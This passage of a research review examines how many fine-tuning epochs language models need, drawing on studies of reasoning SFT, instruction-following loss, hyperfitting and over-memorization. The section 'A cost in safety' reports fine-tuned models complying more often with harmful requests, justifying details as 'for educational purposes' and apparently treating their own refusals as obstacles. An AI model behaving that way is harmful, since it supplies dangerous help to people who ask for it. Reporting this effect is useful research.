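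Repeating a small dataset helped even when a weak teacher wrote the examples, but adding more examples helped only with a stronger teacher. Kopiczko and colleagues also trained Olmo3-7B on solutions by Qwen3-0.6B, a far weaker model than the 8B teacher. At 6,400 updates, average accuracy rose from 2.2 percent with one epoch to 21.6 percent with 32 epochs on 200 examples. Quadrupling the number of updates didn't improve the best average, which was 20.8 percent. With the 8B teacher, the same increase raised the best average from 26.1 to 35.5 percent.

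These results fit the view that fine-tuning elicits reasoning the base model can already do. The examples show the model how to work through a problem at length and then stop, and a failed attempt can show much of that too.

### A dip before the recovery

Other researchers have seen fine-tuning on reasoning data improve math performance and little else. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists severe overfitting and limited generalization among the method's known weaknesses. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that some of these failures come from stopping training too early.

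They trained their main model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on 20,480 math problems with solutions by Qwen3-32B, keeping only solutions with correct answers. The standard run lasted 8 epochs at a batch size of 256 (80 updates per epoch, 640 in all), with a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ and cosine decay.

A separate one-epoch run reproduced the problem people usually report. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 14.7 to 44.3 percent, but the score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows explicit instructions, fell from 64.2 to 54.3. The 8-epoch run finished above the base model on both, with 66.0 on AIME and 68.9 on IFEval. It also improved from 37.5 to 55.1 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, although it had trained only on math.

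Checkpoints from the longer run show an early drop in performance. After 20 updates, a quarter of the first epoch, IFEval had fallen to 35.6 and LiveCodeBench to 15.5, averaged over three random seeds. Answers to MATH500, a set of competition-style math problems, had grown from about 1,100 tokens to 22,700. Performance then recovered as answers got shorter. Math was above its starting level by the middle of the first epoch, but IFEval was still below its starting level after two epochs, at 61.7, and passed it only at the four-epoch checkpoint. Anyone who judged the method after two epochs would have concluded that it damages instruction following.

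The dip begins before the model has seen any example twice, so repetition can't be the cause. The model seems to learn to write at the length of the examples before it can use that length well. In one case that Ren and colleagues describe, the model after 40 updates keeps writing that its approach to a geometry problem is stuck, but never switches to a simpler one and runs out of tokens. By the end of training, it solves the problem a second way, gets a different result, and goes back to fix the mistake.

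Part of the gain over the single-epoch model must come from learning to stop again, because after one epoch the model often produces endless output. But the base model could already finish its answers, which were about 1,000 tokens each on GPQA, and it scored 41.8 percent there. After 8 epochs it scored 63.3 percent. That gain over the base model is much better evidence of improved reasoning than the gain over the single-epoch model.

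The pattern is fairly robust. It also appeared with a different teacher, with programming examples instead of math, and with Granite-4.1-8B, a model from another family. Gemma3-27B also improved late in training, but more erratically.

### More passes or more updates

Ren and colleagues compared three schedules of 640 updates each to separate the effect of repetition from that of extra updates. The table also includes their shorter one-epoch run.

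| Examples | Batch size | Epochs | Updates | AIME 2024 | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 256 | 1 | 80 | 44.3 | 44.6 | 54.3 |
| 20,480 | 32 | 1 | 640 | 48.0 | 46.8 | 59.8 |
| about 2,500 | 32 | 8 | 640 | 61.7 | 59.9 | 63.4 |
| 20,480 | 256 | 8 | 640 | 66.0 | 63.3 | 68.9 |

The two middle rows give the cleanest comparison because they have the same batch size and the same number of updates. Eight passes over about 2,500 examples beat one pass over 20,480 by nearly 14 points on AIME and 13 on GPQA. The single pass did better on only one of nine benchmarks, HaluEval, which tests whether the model can spot false statements. This agrees with Kopiczko and colleagues and shows that their result doesn't depend on their unusual batch size of one.

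In the first two rows, cutting the batch size gave the model eight times as many updates from the same single pass, but its AIME score rose by less than four points. Keeping the batch size at 256 and making eight passes raised the score by almost 22 points. The number of updates alone doesn't seem to explain the benefit of the longer run, although one learning rate may not suit both batch sizes.

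New examples still helped. With epochs and updates both fixed, the run on the full set beat the run on an eighth of it by about four points on AIME and five on IFEval. The full-set run also processed eight times as much text, so training on the small set was more efficient. But if you already have 20,000 good examples, these results are no reason to discard most of them.

### Pushing past eight epochs

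Ren and colleagues then tried to make the same model overfit. They doubled the run to 16 epochs, next held the learning rate constant instead of letting it decay, and finally doubled the constant rate as well. These are the scores at the end of each run:

| Schedule | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14.7 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 |
| 8 epochs, $5 \times 10^{-5}$, decay | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
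| 16 epochs, $5 \times 10^{-5}$, decay | 68.7 | 58.0 | 63.3 | 65.6 |
| 16 epochs, $5 \times 10^{-5}$, constant | 64.7 | 54.7 | 62.3 | 60.9 |
| 16 epochs, $10^{-4}$, constant | 37.0 | 30.9 | 49.7 | 49.5 |

With decay, 8 epochs gave almost all the benefit of 16 with half the compute. Going from 8 to 16 raised math and programming scores by about three points, left GPQA unchanged and lowered IFEval by about three. The standard run's final AIME score varied by nearly two points across seeds, so the AIME gain is barely distinguishable from noise.

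A constant learning rate hurt instruction following first. The IFEval score stayed at about 67 percent through the tenth epoch, then fell below the base model's score by the end of training, while math and science scores hardly changed. O'Neill and colleagues saw the same kind of damage in their eight-epoch run at a constant rate.

Performance fell on all the benchmarks only when the learning rate was both constant and high. That run peaked around the fourth epoch, with 56.7 percent on AIME, and ended below the base model on both programming and instruction following. The decline was uneven. GPQA accuracy was 42.3 percent after 12 epochs, 57.2 after 14 and 49.7 after 16, while the average GPQA answer went from 23,700 tokens to 10,100 and back up to 16,500. A model that had slowly memorized its training set would probably get worse more smoothly. This one seems to have gone back and forth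 between finishing its answers and running on endlessly because its weights were still changing a lot with each update.

For this model and dataset, 16 epochs did no serious harm as long as the learning rate decayed. This doesn't show that 16 epochs is safe in general, because 20,480 examples is at the large end of what counts as a small dataset here, and Ren and colleagues didn't run the same stress test on 1,000 examples.

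### Models and data that don't recover

More epochs did not make up for a weak model. Qwen3-1.7B, trained on the same data for the same 8 epochs, fell from 58.9 to 56.2 percent on MATH500 and from 14.3 to 9.4 on GPQA. Its average MATH500 answer grew from 1,700 tokens to 16,800. On one number-theory problem it found the right candidates early, then repeated the same check dozens of times until it ran out of tokens. Qwen3-4B did better: its AIME score rose from 11.0 to 30.7, but its IFEval score ended slightly below where it started.

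Performance didn't recover with poor data either. Ren and colleagues trained the 14B model on human-written solutions to the same problems. These solutions were short and often skipped steps, and the model ended at 20.4 percent on LiveCodeBench and 52.8 on IFEval, both well below the base model's scores. Kopiczko and colleagues saw no visible harm from training on wrong final answers, so wrong answers may matter less than missing reasoning.

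The most useful comparison for other kinds of fine-tuning is training on the Qwen3-32B examples with the thinking removed, leaving only the final solution. Scores showed no comparable dip. Halfway through the first epoch, the 14B model already scored higher than it had before training on MATH500 and IFEval, and a reward model's score for its open-ended answers was 1.97, close to the 2.11 it reached after 8 epochs. Some scores kept improving slowly, but stopping early would have lost much less than it did with the long reasoning examples. The need for many epochs seems to come largely from the long reasoning itself, so the epoch counts in these studies are a poor guide for datasets of short responses.

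### A cost in safety

Training on the long reasoning examples also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, although none of the training data was about harmful topics. Ren and colleagues gave the 14B model 300 such requests and had GPT-4.1 judge the answers. The base model fully complied with 20.0 percent of the requests, compared with 53.7 percent after 8 epochs on the long examples and 23.3 percent after 8 epochs on the versions without thinking.

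The fine-tuned model often began with a warning, reasoned that the request was "for educational purposes", and then supplied the details. A keyword-based detector found this kind of self-justification in 67.3 percent of responses after training on long reasoning, compared with 6.3 percent for the base model. Ren and colleagues suspect that the model has learned to keep working around obstacles and treats its own refusal as one of them.

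This comparison shows the effect of long reasoning but not how much the number of epochs added. Full compliance averaged 44.8 percent across the run's checkpoints, so much of the damage was probably there well before the last epoch. Training for fewer epochs may not prevent the damage, and someone who picks a checkpoint by math accuracy alone wouldn't notice it.

### When the examples leave out steps

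Long reasoning takes a lot of compute to generate for every answer, so some developers train on shortened versions. In *Zipping the Thought*, Matsutani, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found that repetition helped with one shortening method and hurt with another.

They used an artificial task in which the model applies a chain of additions, subtractions and multiplications to a starting number, with all arithmetic modulo 23. Suppose the chain starts at $s_0$ and applies the operations $f_1$ and then $f_2$. A fully explicit example writes both steps:

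$$s_1 = f_1(s_0), \qquad s_2 = f_2(s_1)$$

A "composed" example puts both operations in one line, $s_2 = f_2(f_1(s_0))$, and leaves out the intermediate value $s_1$. An "implicit" example shows only $s_2 = f_2(s_1)$, so the model has to work out $s_1$ without writing down how.

Matsutani and colleagues trained two models of about 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on chains of 8, 16 and 24 operations, and tested them on chains of 32 to 104. Going from 1 to 64 epochs on the same 6,000 examples improved accuracy with the composed format and lowered it with the implicit one. They suspect that models trained on implicit examples memorize the training problems or adapt too closely to their length. That seems plausible, since an example that hides half of its operations shows less of the procedure the model needs to learn, which makes memorizing answers more likely.

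Their results also limit the case for repeating a small set instead of collecting a larger one. They compared 64 epochs on 6,000 examples with one epoch on 384,000, which takes the same computation. Both shortened formats gained more from the extra variety than the explicit format did. The task is synthetic, and the test rewards a method that extends to much longer chains, so the result may not carry over to AIME problems. But if the training examples use condensed reasoning to save tokens, 32 passes over a small set may not work as well as they did for Olmo3-7B.

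## The case for stopping after one to three epochs

Stopping early can be right even when later epochs don't hurt performance on the target task. The argument is that after two or three passes over ordinary fine-tuning data, a model does the task about as well as it ever will. Further passes add little and can weaken abilities that the task's test doesn't measure, such as following a new kind of instruction. It is therefore better to use spare time to collect more examples than to repeat the old ones.

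This argument doesn't rely on validation loss. Someone can accept that InstructGPT and LIMA gave better answers after their loss began to rise, and still think that the people and models comparing those answers missed the harm done by the extra epochs.

### Eight epochs on four customers' tasks

O'Neill and colleagues ran the most direct test of this. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, for 1, 2, 4 and 8 epochs on 5,000 examples. They did this for four tasks they call support, leasing, security and docs, which gave 16 combinations of model, method and task. Prompts averaged between 4,000 and 20,000 tokens, and answers averaged from about 150 tokens on support to 3,000 on docs.

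Validation loss rose after about two epochs in all 16 combinations, and it rose even more steeply for Qwen3-1.7B, which was added to check a smaller size. A language model also graded each task on its own measure, such as the share of leasing answers with no critical error.

In their account of the experiment, O'Neill and colleagues write that the task score "holds or rises" through eight epochs, but in their summaries they write that it "does not improve" after about two. Both could be roughly true if the gains were small and uneven, but they lead to different advice. If the score rose, the customer has to weigh the better result against the drawbacks of the extra epochs, whereas if it only held, the extra epochs bring no gain on the task. The account of the experiment doesn't give the average change, so it is hard to tell which description is more accurate.

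The evaluation also strongly favors longer training, because extra epochs make a model imitate answers the evaluator has already accepted. If it still shows little gain after two epochs, that is a good reason to stop. Someone who favors more epochs could reply that the customers helped design the evaluation and that a high score on it is what they want.

All three authors work at Baseten, a company that sells AI model services. Baseten wouldn't obviously gain from recommending fewer epochs. Its commercial interest matters more for claims about the quality of the training data, which its own method produced. The customers' datasets are private, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment.

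### What the extra epochs cost

Because the evaluators weren't independent of the training data, O'Neill and colleagues also tested the models' instruction following on IFEval. The 8B model scored 0.78 before fine-tuning. The steepest fall they describe was for Qwen3-8B after full fine-tuning on the support task, from 0.73 at two epochs to 0.34 at eight. Scores fell by similar amounts with LoRA and full fine-tuning.

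IFEval scores fell with more epochs in about half of the combinations, most steeply on tasks with many instructions. On the extraction tasks, the scores were already low and stayed flat. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that most of the damage comes from fine-tuning at all, and that extra epochs only add to it. That fits the extraction tasks but not the support run, where the score fell by about 0.05 in the first two epochs and another 0.39 over the next six. For a task like that one, stopping at two epochs would have preserved most of the model's ability to follow instructions.

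Some of the drop in IFEval comes from the training settings. On support, the eight-epoch run at a constant learning rate scored much lower on IFEval than the run with decay, and its task score was lower too. Decay reduced the drop but didn't prevent it, since that run still lost half of the original 0.78. The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also mattered. In one-epoch runs on Qwen3-8B, replacing the usual AdamW with the newer Muon raised IFEval by an average of 0.09 and left task scores about the same.

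At batch sizes of 8 and 16, which worked best for leasing and docs, two epochs over this study's 5,000 examples also take 625 to 1,250 updates. That is more than LIMA's training took in 15 epochs on 1,000 examples. The study's results are therefore a warning about long training on one narrow task, but they don't show that 15 epochs is too many for a much smaller dataset.

The kind of data also seems to matter. When Ren and colleagues trained on long reasoning examples, IFEval scores fell early but had recovered by the end of eight epochs, possibly because their examples showed a general way of working through problems, while each customer's examples showed a single job. A model trained on the same job thousands of times may learn to do it regardless of the prompt.

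A lower IFEval score may not matter if the model will only ever see one kind of prompt. O'Neill and colleagues worry about it because customers might change their instructions after deployment. They also tested each model on the other three customers' tasks, and after the longest training every score was between 0.05 and 0.44 below the untuned model's. They don't break that result down by epoch, so much of the decline may have happened in the first one.

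### New examples instead of more passes

Validation loss started to rise after two epochs on 5,000 examples, and larger datasets hardly changed the best number of epochs. O'Neill and colleagues tested this by training both 8B models with LoRA on three of the tasks, using 10,000 and 15,000 examples and runs of 1, 2 and 4 epochs. In all 12 combinations of model, task and dataset size, four epochs gave a higher loss than the better of one and two.

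New examples did lower the loss. One pass over 10,000 examples takes as much training as two passes over 5,000, and in 12 comparisons matched this way, the larger set always gave a lower loss, by 16 percent on average. Going from 10,000 to 15,000 examples lowered the loss in all 18 comparisons, by an average of 5.9 percent. These 18 were presumably matched by number of epochs, which would mean the larger set also had 50 percent more updates. The paper's wording suggests that they were matched by amount of training, but 1, 2 or 4 epochs over 10,000 examples never equal 1, 2 or 4 epochs over 15,000.

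New data helps more on some tasks than on others. In one-epoch runs, going from 5,000 to 15,000 examples cut the loss by about 20 percent on leasing but only about 8 percent on security. These reductions were nearly the same for models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

This argument for new data rests almost entirely on validation loss, which did not track task scores when the number of epochs changed. Loss was a much better guide when the number of epochs stayed the same. O'Neill and colleagues compared 220 one-epoch runs that differed in learning rate and batch size. For a given model, dataset and training method, runs with lower loss tended to get higher task scores, with rank correlations between -0.38 and -0.88 (-1 would mean that lower loss always came with a higher score). That supports using loss to choose a learning rate, but using it to compare one epoch on 10,000 examples with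 two epochs on 5,000 is riskier, because the number of epochs also changes.

There is little direct evidence on the larger datasets. O'Neill and colleagues scored each of these models on only 50 examples of its task, and these task scores sometimes peaked at four epochs. IFEval scores, measured on 50 prompts, fell between one and four epochs in 10 of the 12 combinations, by a mean of 0.15. O'Neill and colleagues write that more examples and fewer repeats would have preserved instruction following, but they don't report IFEval scores comparing new with repeated examples at the same number of updates. It's therefore hard to say whether repetition causes the damage or whether any long training on a narrow task would.

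A company with an automatic evaluator can generate thousands of new examples, but someone who has spent weeks writing 500 by hand can't easily write another 500. They have to choose between more passes over the same data and stopping.

### Ten epochs of math problems

A model can also lose abilities closely related to the task. In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for such losses in models trained to solve math problems. They define "over-memorization" as a state in which a model gives low probability to a test set's reference solutions but still gets most final answers right.

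They explain it by how the training loss works. At each position in a solution, the gradient for the score of a possible next token $j$ is

$$p_j - \mathbf{1}\{j = y\}$$

where $p_j$ is the model's probability for that token, $y$ is the token in the training example, and the second term is 1 when the two match and 0 otherwise. Each update raises the score of the token in the example and lowers the scores of all the others, including those that would have started a different but valid solution. After many passes, the model strongly prefers one way of solving each kind of problem. That way usually works, so accuracy holds, but the model has less to fall back on when the problem looks unfamiliar.

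In their main experiment, Ruan and colleagues trained LLaMA-3.1-8B with LoRA for ten epochs on 100,000 problems from MetaMathQA, a dataset built from GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). They compared checkpoints from the end of epochs 3 and 10. Between the two, perplexity on GSM8K's reference solutions grew about 4.5-fold. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Test | Epoch 3 | Epoch 10 |
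|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.6 | 76.4 |
| MATH | 28.9 | 28.5 |
| Six less familiar benchmarks, average | 60.2 | 58.1 |
| GSM8K with an added sentence, average | 74.1 | 72.4 |

The last row is for prompts with a harmless sentence added, such as "First, let's tackle this step by step together." Averaged over four versions, the addition lowered the epoch-3 model's score by 1.5 points and the epoch-10 model's by 4.0.

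These gaps are small, and some are weaker evidence than they look. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so chance alone gives each score a standard error of about 1.2 points, and the table compares two checkpoints from only one run. About half of the gap on the less familiar benchmarks comes from the science and math questions in MMLU, where accuracy fell from 17.9 to 12.0 percent. Those questions have four options, so guessing would score 25 percent. Both models must often have failed to give a usable answer, which is a different problem from weak reasoning. Without those questions, the gap shrinks to 1.2 points, and the epoch-10 model did better on one of the five remaining benchmarks.

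The learning rate is a bigger problem. The main experiment used $2 \times 10^{-4}$, but Ruan and colleagues found that this rate was best for 5,000 examples and a rate ten times lower was best for 100,000. At the lower rate, perplexity was still fairly low after ten epochs and took about twenty to reach a level similar to the main experiment's at epoch 10. Some of the damage at epoch 10 may come from a learning rate that was too high for so much data.

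The epoch-3 model was also saved before training finished, when the learning rate was still about 70 percent of its peak. A separate three-epoch run might have scored higher on GSM8K, leaving the later epochs with no advantage. It might also have lost some of the flexibility that made the epoch-3 checkpoint look better elsewhere.

### Confidence and privacy

The epoch-10 model was also overconfident. Ruan and colleagues measured the model's confidence in each answer as the average probability of its tokens, then compared confidence with how often the answers were right. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.145 after three epochs and 0.204 after ten, when most answers had a confidence above 0.9. Token probabilities from the later model would therefore be less useful for deciding which answers a person should check.

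Its answers were also less varied, so when the models could try each problem three or more times, the epoch-3 model solved more problems at least once.

The difference between three and ten epochs was clearer for privacy. In a membership inference attack, someone with access to a model tries to tell whether a given example was in its training data. Ruan and colleagues tried four such attacks on 500 training examples and 500 similar unseen ones. The strongest attack ranked a random training example above a random unseen one 65 percent of the time after three epochs and 75.5 percent after ten, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With its threshold set to wrongly flag 5 percent of unseen examples, it correctly flagged 14 percent of training examples after three epochs and 26 percent after ten. For a company training on customers' private messages, this may be a better reason to stop early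 than a two-point fall on a benchmark. It matters much less if the examples are already public.

### Evidence for more epochs in the same paper

Ruan and colleagues recommend one to four epochs, but some of their results favor the upper end of that range or more epochs than that. In an experiment closer to ordinary instruction tuning, they trained LLaMA-3.1-8B on 10,000 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca and measured its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4o as the judge.

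| Epoch | Test perplexity | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.90 | 5.9 |
| 2 | 2.95 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 3.23 | 10.3 |
| 6 | 6.67 | 11.6 |
| 8 | 12.65 | 10.1 |
| 10 | 21.88 | 10.8 |

Someone who stopped at the lowest perplexity would have used one epoch and got about half of the best win rate. Three epochs were enough for nearly all of the gain, since the later differences are small enough to be noise. The table supports training past the first epoch but gives little reason to go beyond three. It doesn't show how training affected the model's other abilities.

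The results on code also support stopping early, but more weakly. When trained on 10,000 programming examples, the model solved 47.0 percent of HumanEval problems at epoch 2 and 50.6 percent at epoch 10, a difference of only six problems out of 164.

In another comparison, which used LoRA on math, validation accuracy was best at epoch 9 and validation perplexity was best at epoch 2. Epoch 9 scored 1.3 points higher than epoch 2 on the familiar tests and 2.7 points lower on the unfamiliar ones. With PiSSA, a variant of LoRA that starts from the most important directions in the original weights, epoch 10 beat epoch 2 by almost three points on the familiar tests and matched it on the unfamiliar ones. Epoch 1 did best on the unfamiliar tests with both methods. In these runs, the harm from training past epoch 2 therefore depended on the method.

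### Fixing the damage without stopping early

The case for stopping early is weaker if other changes can prevent the damage. Ruan and colleagues tried two, one of which was to average the weights of the checkpoints from epochs 3 and 10. The averaged model scored 78.5 percent on GSM8K and 61.4 percent on the less familiar benchmarks, higher than either checkpoint on both. Averaging takes no further training, but you have to train for all ten epochs first.

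They also changed the loss so that tokens the model already predicts well count for less:

$$-\sum_{t} (1 - p_t)\,\log p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability the model assigns to the $t$-th token of the training answer. A token's loss counts at 1 percent of its usual weight if this probability is 0.99, and at 80 percent if it is 0.2. Text the model has already learned therefore has little effect on training. With this loss, the average on the less familiar benchmarks was 60.2 percent after three epochs and 60.9 percent after ten, so the decline disappeared. GSM8K accuracy was 76.4 percent at epoch 10, the same as with ordinary training.

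The differences are again small and come from the same dataset, but they help the case for more epochs. If reweighting the loss removes the harm, the number of passes isn't harmful in itself. But most people train with the ordinary loss, and for them the simplest remedy is still to stop sooner. Ruan and colleagues suggest choosing a checkpoint by first ruling out those with high validation perplexity and then taking the most accurate of the rest, though they don't give a general cutoff for "high".

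### Other reports of an early peak

Two epochs can be enough even when the goal is to memorize facts. In *MEMO*, Quek, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models to store the contents of a collection of documents so that a larger model could query them. Accuracy for most of these models peaked at the second of three epochs, then changed little or fell slightly. But the training sets had between 660,000 and 1.64 million question-answer pairs, and many pairs restated facts from other pairs, so one epoch could include the same fact many times. The learning rate also stayed constant after warmup, so no checkpoint benefited from decay. These results are therefore weak evidence about how many epochs to use with a few thousand distinct examples.

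Large batches may delay overfitting. In *Loop the Loopies!*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) write that ordinary fine-tuning often begins to overfit between the second and fourth epochs. They trained their own model for about ten epochs with more than 1,000 long sequences per batch, and its general-knowledge scores kept rising. They suspect that averaging over so many examples keeps each update from fitting a few of them too closely. But that run used 2 trillion tokens in total, and the method is poorly suited to small datasets because a batch that size would allow only one update per epoch with 1,000 examples.

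A leak between training and validation data can make extra epochs look better than they are. One early user of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, found that a second epoch worsened validation loss on every dataset but one. By checking the loss token by token, the user found that some text in that dataset was in both the training and validation sets. More epochs had helped only on the duplicated text and had done harm everywhere else. The user wasn't sure whether the general pattern was specific to GPT-J or even due to a bug in the training code. Duplicates can mislead any held-out test, not just validation loss, which people who favor more epochs would call the wrong test anyway. A model that has memorized an answer will also do well on a test that grades answers if the same prompt comes up again. Small datasets often contain several versions of one prompt, and those versions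 should all go on the same side of the split.

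## What a rising validation loss does and does not show

When validation loss rises, the answers a model generates may be getting worse or better, and LIMA's seem to have improved. To tell which is happening, you need to know how many good wordings the task allows and which decoding method the model uses.

### How loss can rise while answers improve

Suppose that at some point in a sentence people would write "large" 70 percent of the time, "big" 20 percent and "huge" 10 percent, and that the model gives the three words those same probabilities. Further training changes the model's probabilities to 97, 2 and 1 percent. If the held-out answer uses "big", the loss on that token rises from $-\ln 0.2 = 1.61$ to $-\ln 0.02 = 3.91$. If it uses "large", the loss falls, but only from 0.36 to 0.03, because it can't go below zero. Averaged over what people write, the loss rises from 0.80 to 1.26, even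 though a model that always picks its most probable word would write "large" both before and after.

The average loss has two parts:

$$-\sum_w p(w)\,\log q(w) = H(p) + D(p\,\|\,q)$$

Here $p(w)$ is how often people write the word $w$, and $q(w)$ is the probability the model gives it. $H(p)$ is the entropy of people's choices, which is 0.80 in the example. No model's loss can go below it, because people vary in which word they write. $D(p\,\|\,q)$ is the divergence, the extra loss from the difference between the model's probabilities and people's. It goes from zero to 0.46.

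The sum weights each word by how often people write it, not by how often the model does. The divergence therefore grows when the model gives too little probability to wordings that people use, even if everything it writes is fine. It also grows when the model shifts probability from several good words to a bad one, and the two cases can't be told apart from the loss alone.

Repeated training tends to increase the divergence because each training example contains only one wording. During the first epoch, examples with similar contexts but different next words lead the model to spread probability across those words. After several passes it can distinguish the examples, so it can lower the training loss by giving nearly all the probability to the next word in each one. It then makes similarly confident predictions on new text, where the reference often uses another word.

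Multiple-choice scores can also improve while loss rises, because they depend on which option the model gives the highest probability. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) tracked an ordinary language model with 1 billion parameters through 64 epochs of pretraining on 1.5 billion tokens. Once the model began to overfit, its loss rose on both right and wrong answers, but it rose more on the wrong ones, so the gap between the two losses kept widening.

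### Hyperfitting

In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024) overfitted models on purpose. They trained each one for 20 epochs on 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens from a collection of fiction, which is 5,000 updates at their batch size of 8. They used a very low learning rate, $10^{-6}$, and no weight decay. Training loss ended close to zero, while validation loss never fell.

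They then gave the models the first 32 tokens of 300 passages from Wikipedia, BBC News and fiction. The models continued each passage using greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Hired readers compared each continuation with the real one. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which they liked the model's text at least as much as the real text, for passages of 256 tokens. The middle column is for the original models with ordinary sampling, which picks at random among the more likely tokens.

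| Model | Original, greedy | Original, sampling | Hyperfitted, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 4.9 | 21.1 | 34.3 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 17.1 | 35.6 | 45.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.6 | 38.5 | 42.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 34.4 | not tested | 52.4 |

Hyperfitting raised the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B on the same passages from 13.1 to 103. It lowered the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, from 3.47 to 1.46. The paper gives no unit for entropy, but the original model's figure fits its perplexity best if the unit is bits. If so, the original model's probabilities implied an average loss of about 3.5 bits per token, and its actual loss was 3.7. After hyperfitting, they implied a loss of 1.5 bits, but the actual loss was 6.7. The model had become far too confident in its predictions of other people's text, but readers preferred the text it wrote.

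The improvement is so large partly because the original models did so badly with greedy decoding, which often made them fall into loops. Given the start of a story about a family holiday, TinyLlama repeated one sentence about a man becoming a father until it reached the length limit. Ordinary sampling breaks many of these loops. For Llama 3.1 8B, hyperfitting beat sampling by only 4.4 points on the long passages and did no better on passages of 128 tokens (50.1 percent against 50.5).

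The hyperfitted models mostly didn't copy their training data. Fewer than 2 percent of their texts shared a run of more than 10 tokens with it. For Llama 3.1 8B, the longest match in each text averaged 5.8 tokens, compared with 4.0 before training. But the longest match in any of its texts rose from 7 tokens to 37, so it did sometimes copy. It also reused more short phrases when the prompt was fiction, and 85 percent of those texts had a match of more than five tokens, up from 38 percent. When Carlsson and colleagues blocked such matches, the readers' score fell only from 42.9 to 41.2 percent.

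Training on the same sequences in a different order changed the model's top choice for about 30 percent of tokens. This is consistent with the model learning one of several acceptable wordings partly by chance.

These experiments are a poor guide to how many epochs a chat model needs. The training data was raw text with no requests to answer, and chat models are already less prone to loops. In long outputs from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, hyperfitting raised the share of distinct tokens among the last 96 from 34.5 to 62.6 percent. In the chat version, the share rose from 55.7 to 62.0 percent, and nobody rated those texts. The study still shows that writing can improve even when held-out loss rises a lot.

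### Why lowering the temperature isn't enough

Since hyperfitted models are so confident, the improvement might come simply from sharper probabilities, which don't require any training. You can sharpen them by lowering the temperature $T$, a number that divides the score $z_i$ of every token before the software turns scores into probabilities:

$$q_T(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even likelier but never changes their order.

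In *Beyond Temperature*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on TinyLlama, which they trained for 260 epochs instead of 20. They lowered the original model's temperature to about 0.59, where its entropy matched the hyperfitted model's. The original model's text stayed as repetitive as before, with 40 percent distinct tokens, compared with 68 percent for the hyperfitted model.

With greedy decoding, that result was almost certain in advance, because changing the temperature can't alter which token ranks first. Hyperfitting does alter it, which is more informative. The hyperfitted TinyLlama's top choice differed from the original model's 43 percent of the time, and about 13 percent of the tokens it picked had ranked below tenth in the original model. Its top choice still matched held-out text about as often as before, while perplexity rose. The "large" and "big" example therefore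 explains why the loss can rise without harm, but the better writing also comes from a different ranking of words.

The useful changes in the new ranking must depend on the context, because a general preference for rarer words doesn't explain them. Li and colleagues took the 500 tokens that hyperfitting had promoted most and raised their scores by the same amount in every context. Repetition got slightly worse even at 1 percent of the full boost, and at 50 percent the text collapsed into loops.

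Hyperfitting changed TinyLlama's internal representations mostly at the end of the network. The original and hyperfitted models' representations stayed similar in the early layers, but the distance between them jumped from 22 to 82 at the last of the 22 layers. There, the hyperfitted model's representations also varied along about 81 more effective dimensions, which may help it separate tokens that the original model represented in nearly the same way.

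Li and colleagues trained LoRA on only the last five layers to check whether those layers are enough to reproduce the effect of hyperfitting. With Llama-3.2-3B, this gave 60 percent distinct tokens, close to the 63 percent from hyperfitting the whole model. With TinyLlama it gave only 47 percent, so the last layers don't seem to account for the whole effect. More strangely, hyperfitting all of Qwen2.5-1.5B barely reduced its repeated word pairs, from 66 to 65 percent, but training only the last five layers cut them to 21 percent.

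The effect appeared well before the end of the 260 epochs. With Llama-3.2-3B, the share of distinct tokens had nearly doubled by epoch 20 and usually peaked between epochs 80 and 140. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their main measures are based on word counts and can't be used to judge whether the text is accurate.

### When a rising loss is a real warning

If a task has only one right wording, such as copying an invoice number or choosing a label, people's answers don't vary and $H(p)$ is zero, so a rise in loss can't come from acceptable alternatives. But it can still come from the model becoming more confident in a few answers it already got wrong. Exact matches are easy to count for these tasks, and the count shows whether the model makes more mistakes.

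Ordinary prose can be worded in many ways, but a date in it has only one right value. Validation loss averages over all the tokens, so a model can forget a fact without changing the loss much. In one example from Carlsson and colleagues, the hyperfitted Llama 3.1 8B gives a detailed account of how the states ratified the Twelfth Amendment to the US Constitution in 1805. They ratified it in 1804, as the original model wrote. The original model made other mistakes, such as writing that the senator John Breckinridge, who died in 1806, fought in the War of 1812. Both passages read well enough that someone who doesn't check the facts could miss the errors.

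The models also lost some knowledge through hyperfitting, but the size of the rise in loss didn't indicate how much. On MMLU without examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 65.4 to 58.9 percent, while DeepSeek 7B's fell from 46.4 to 44.5. But perplexity on the text of the questions rose by about 40 percent for Llama and more than tripled for DeepSeek.

A rising loss matters more directly to anyone who relies on the model's probabilities, because confident mistakes raise the loss most and also make the probabilities misleading. Ruan and colleagues found this overconfidence in their over-memorized models. Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, saw it grow within four epochs when they trained Llama-3-8B on 12,000 math problems with only the final answers. By the end, only a small portion of the model's highly confident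 answers were right.

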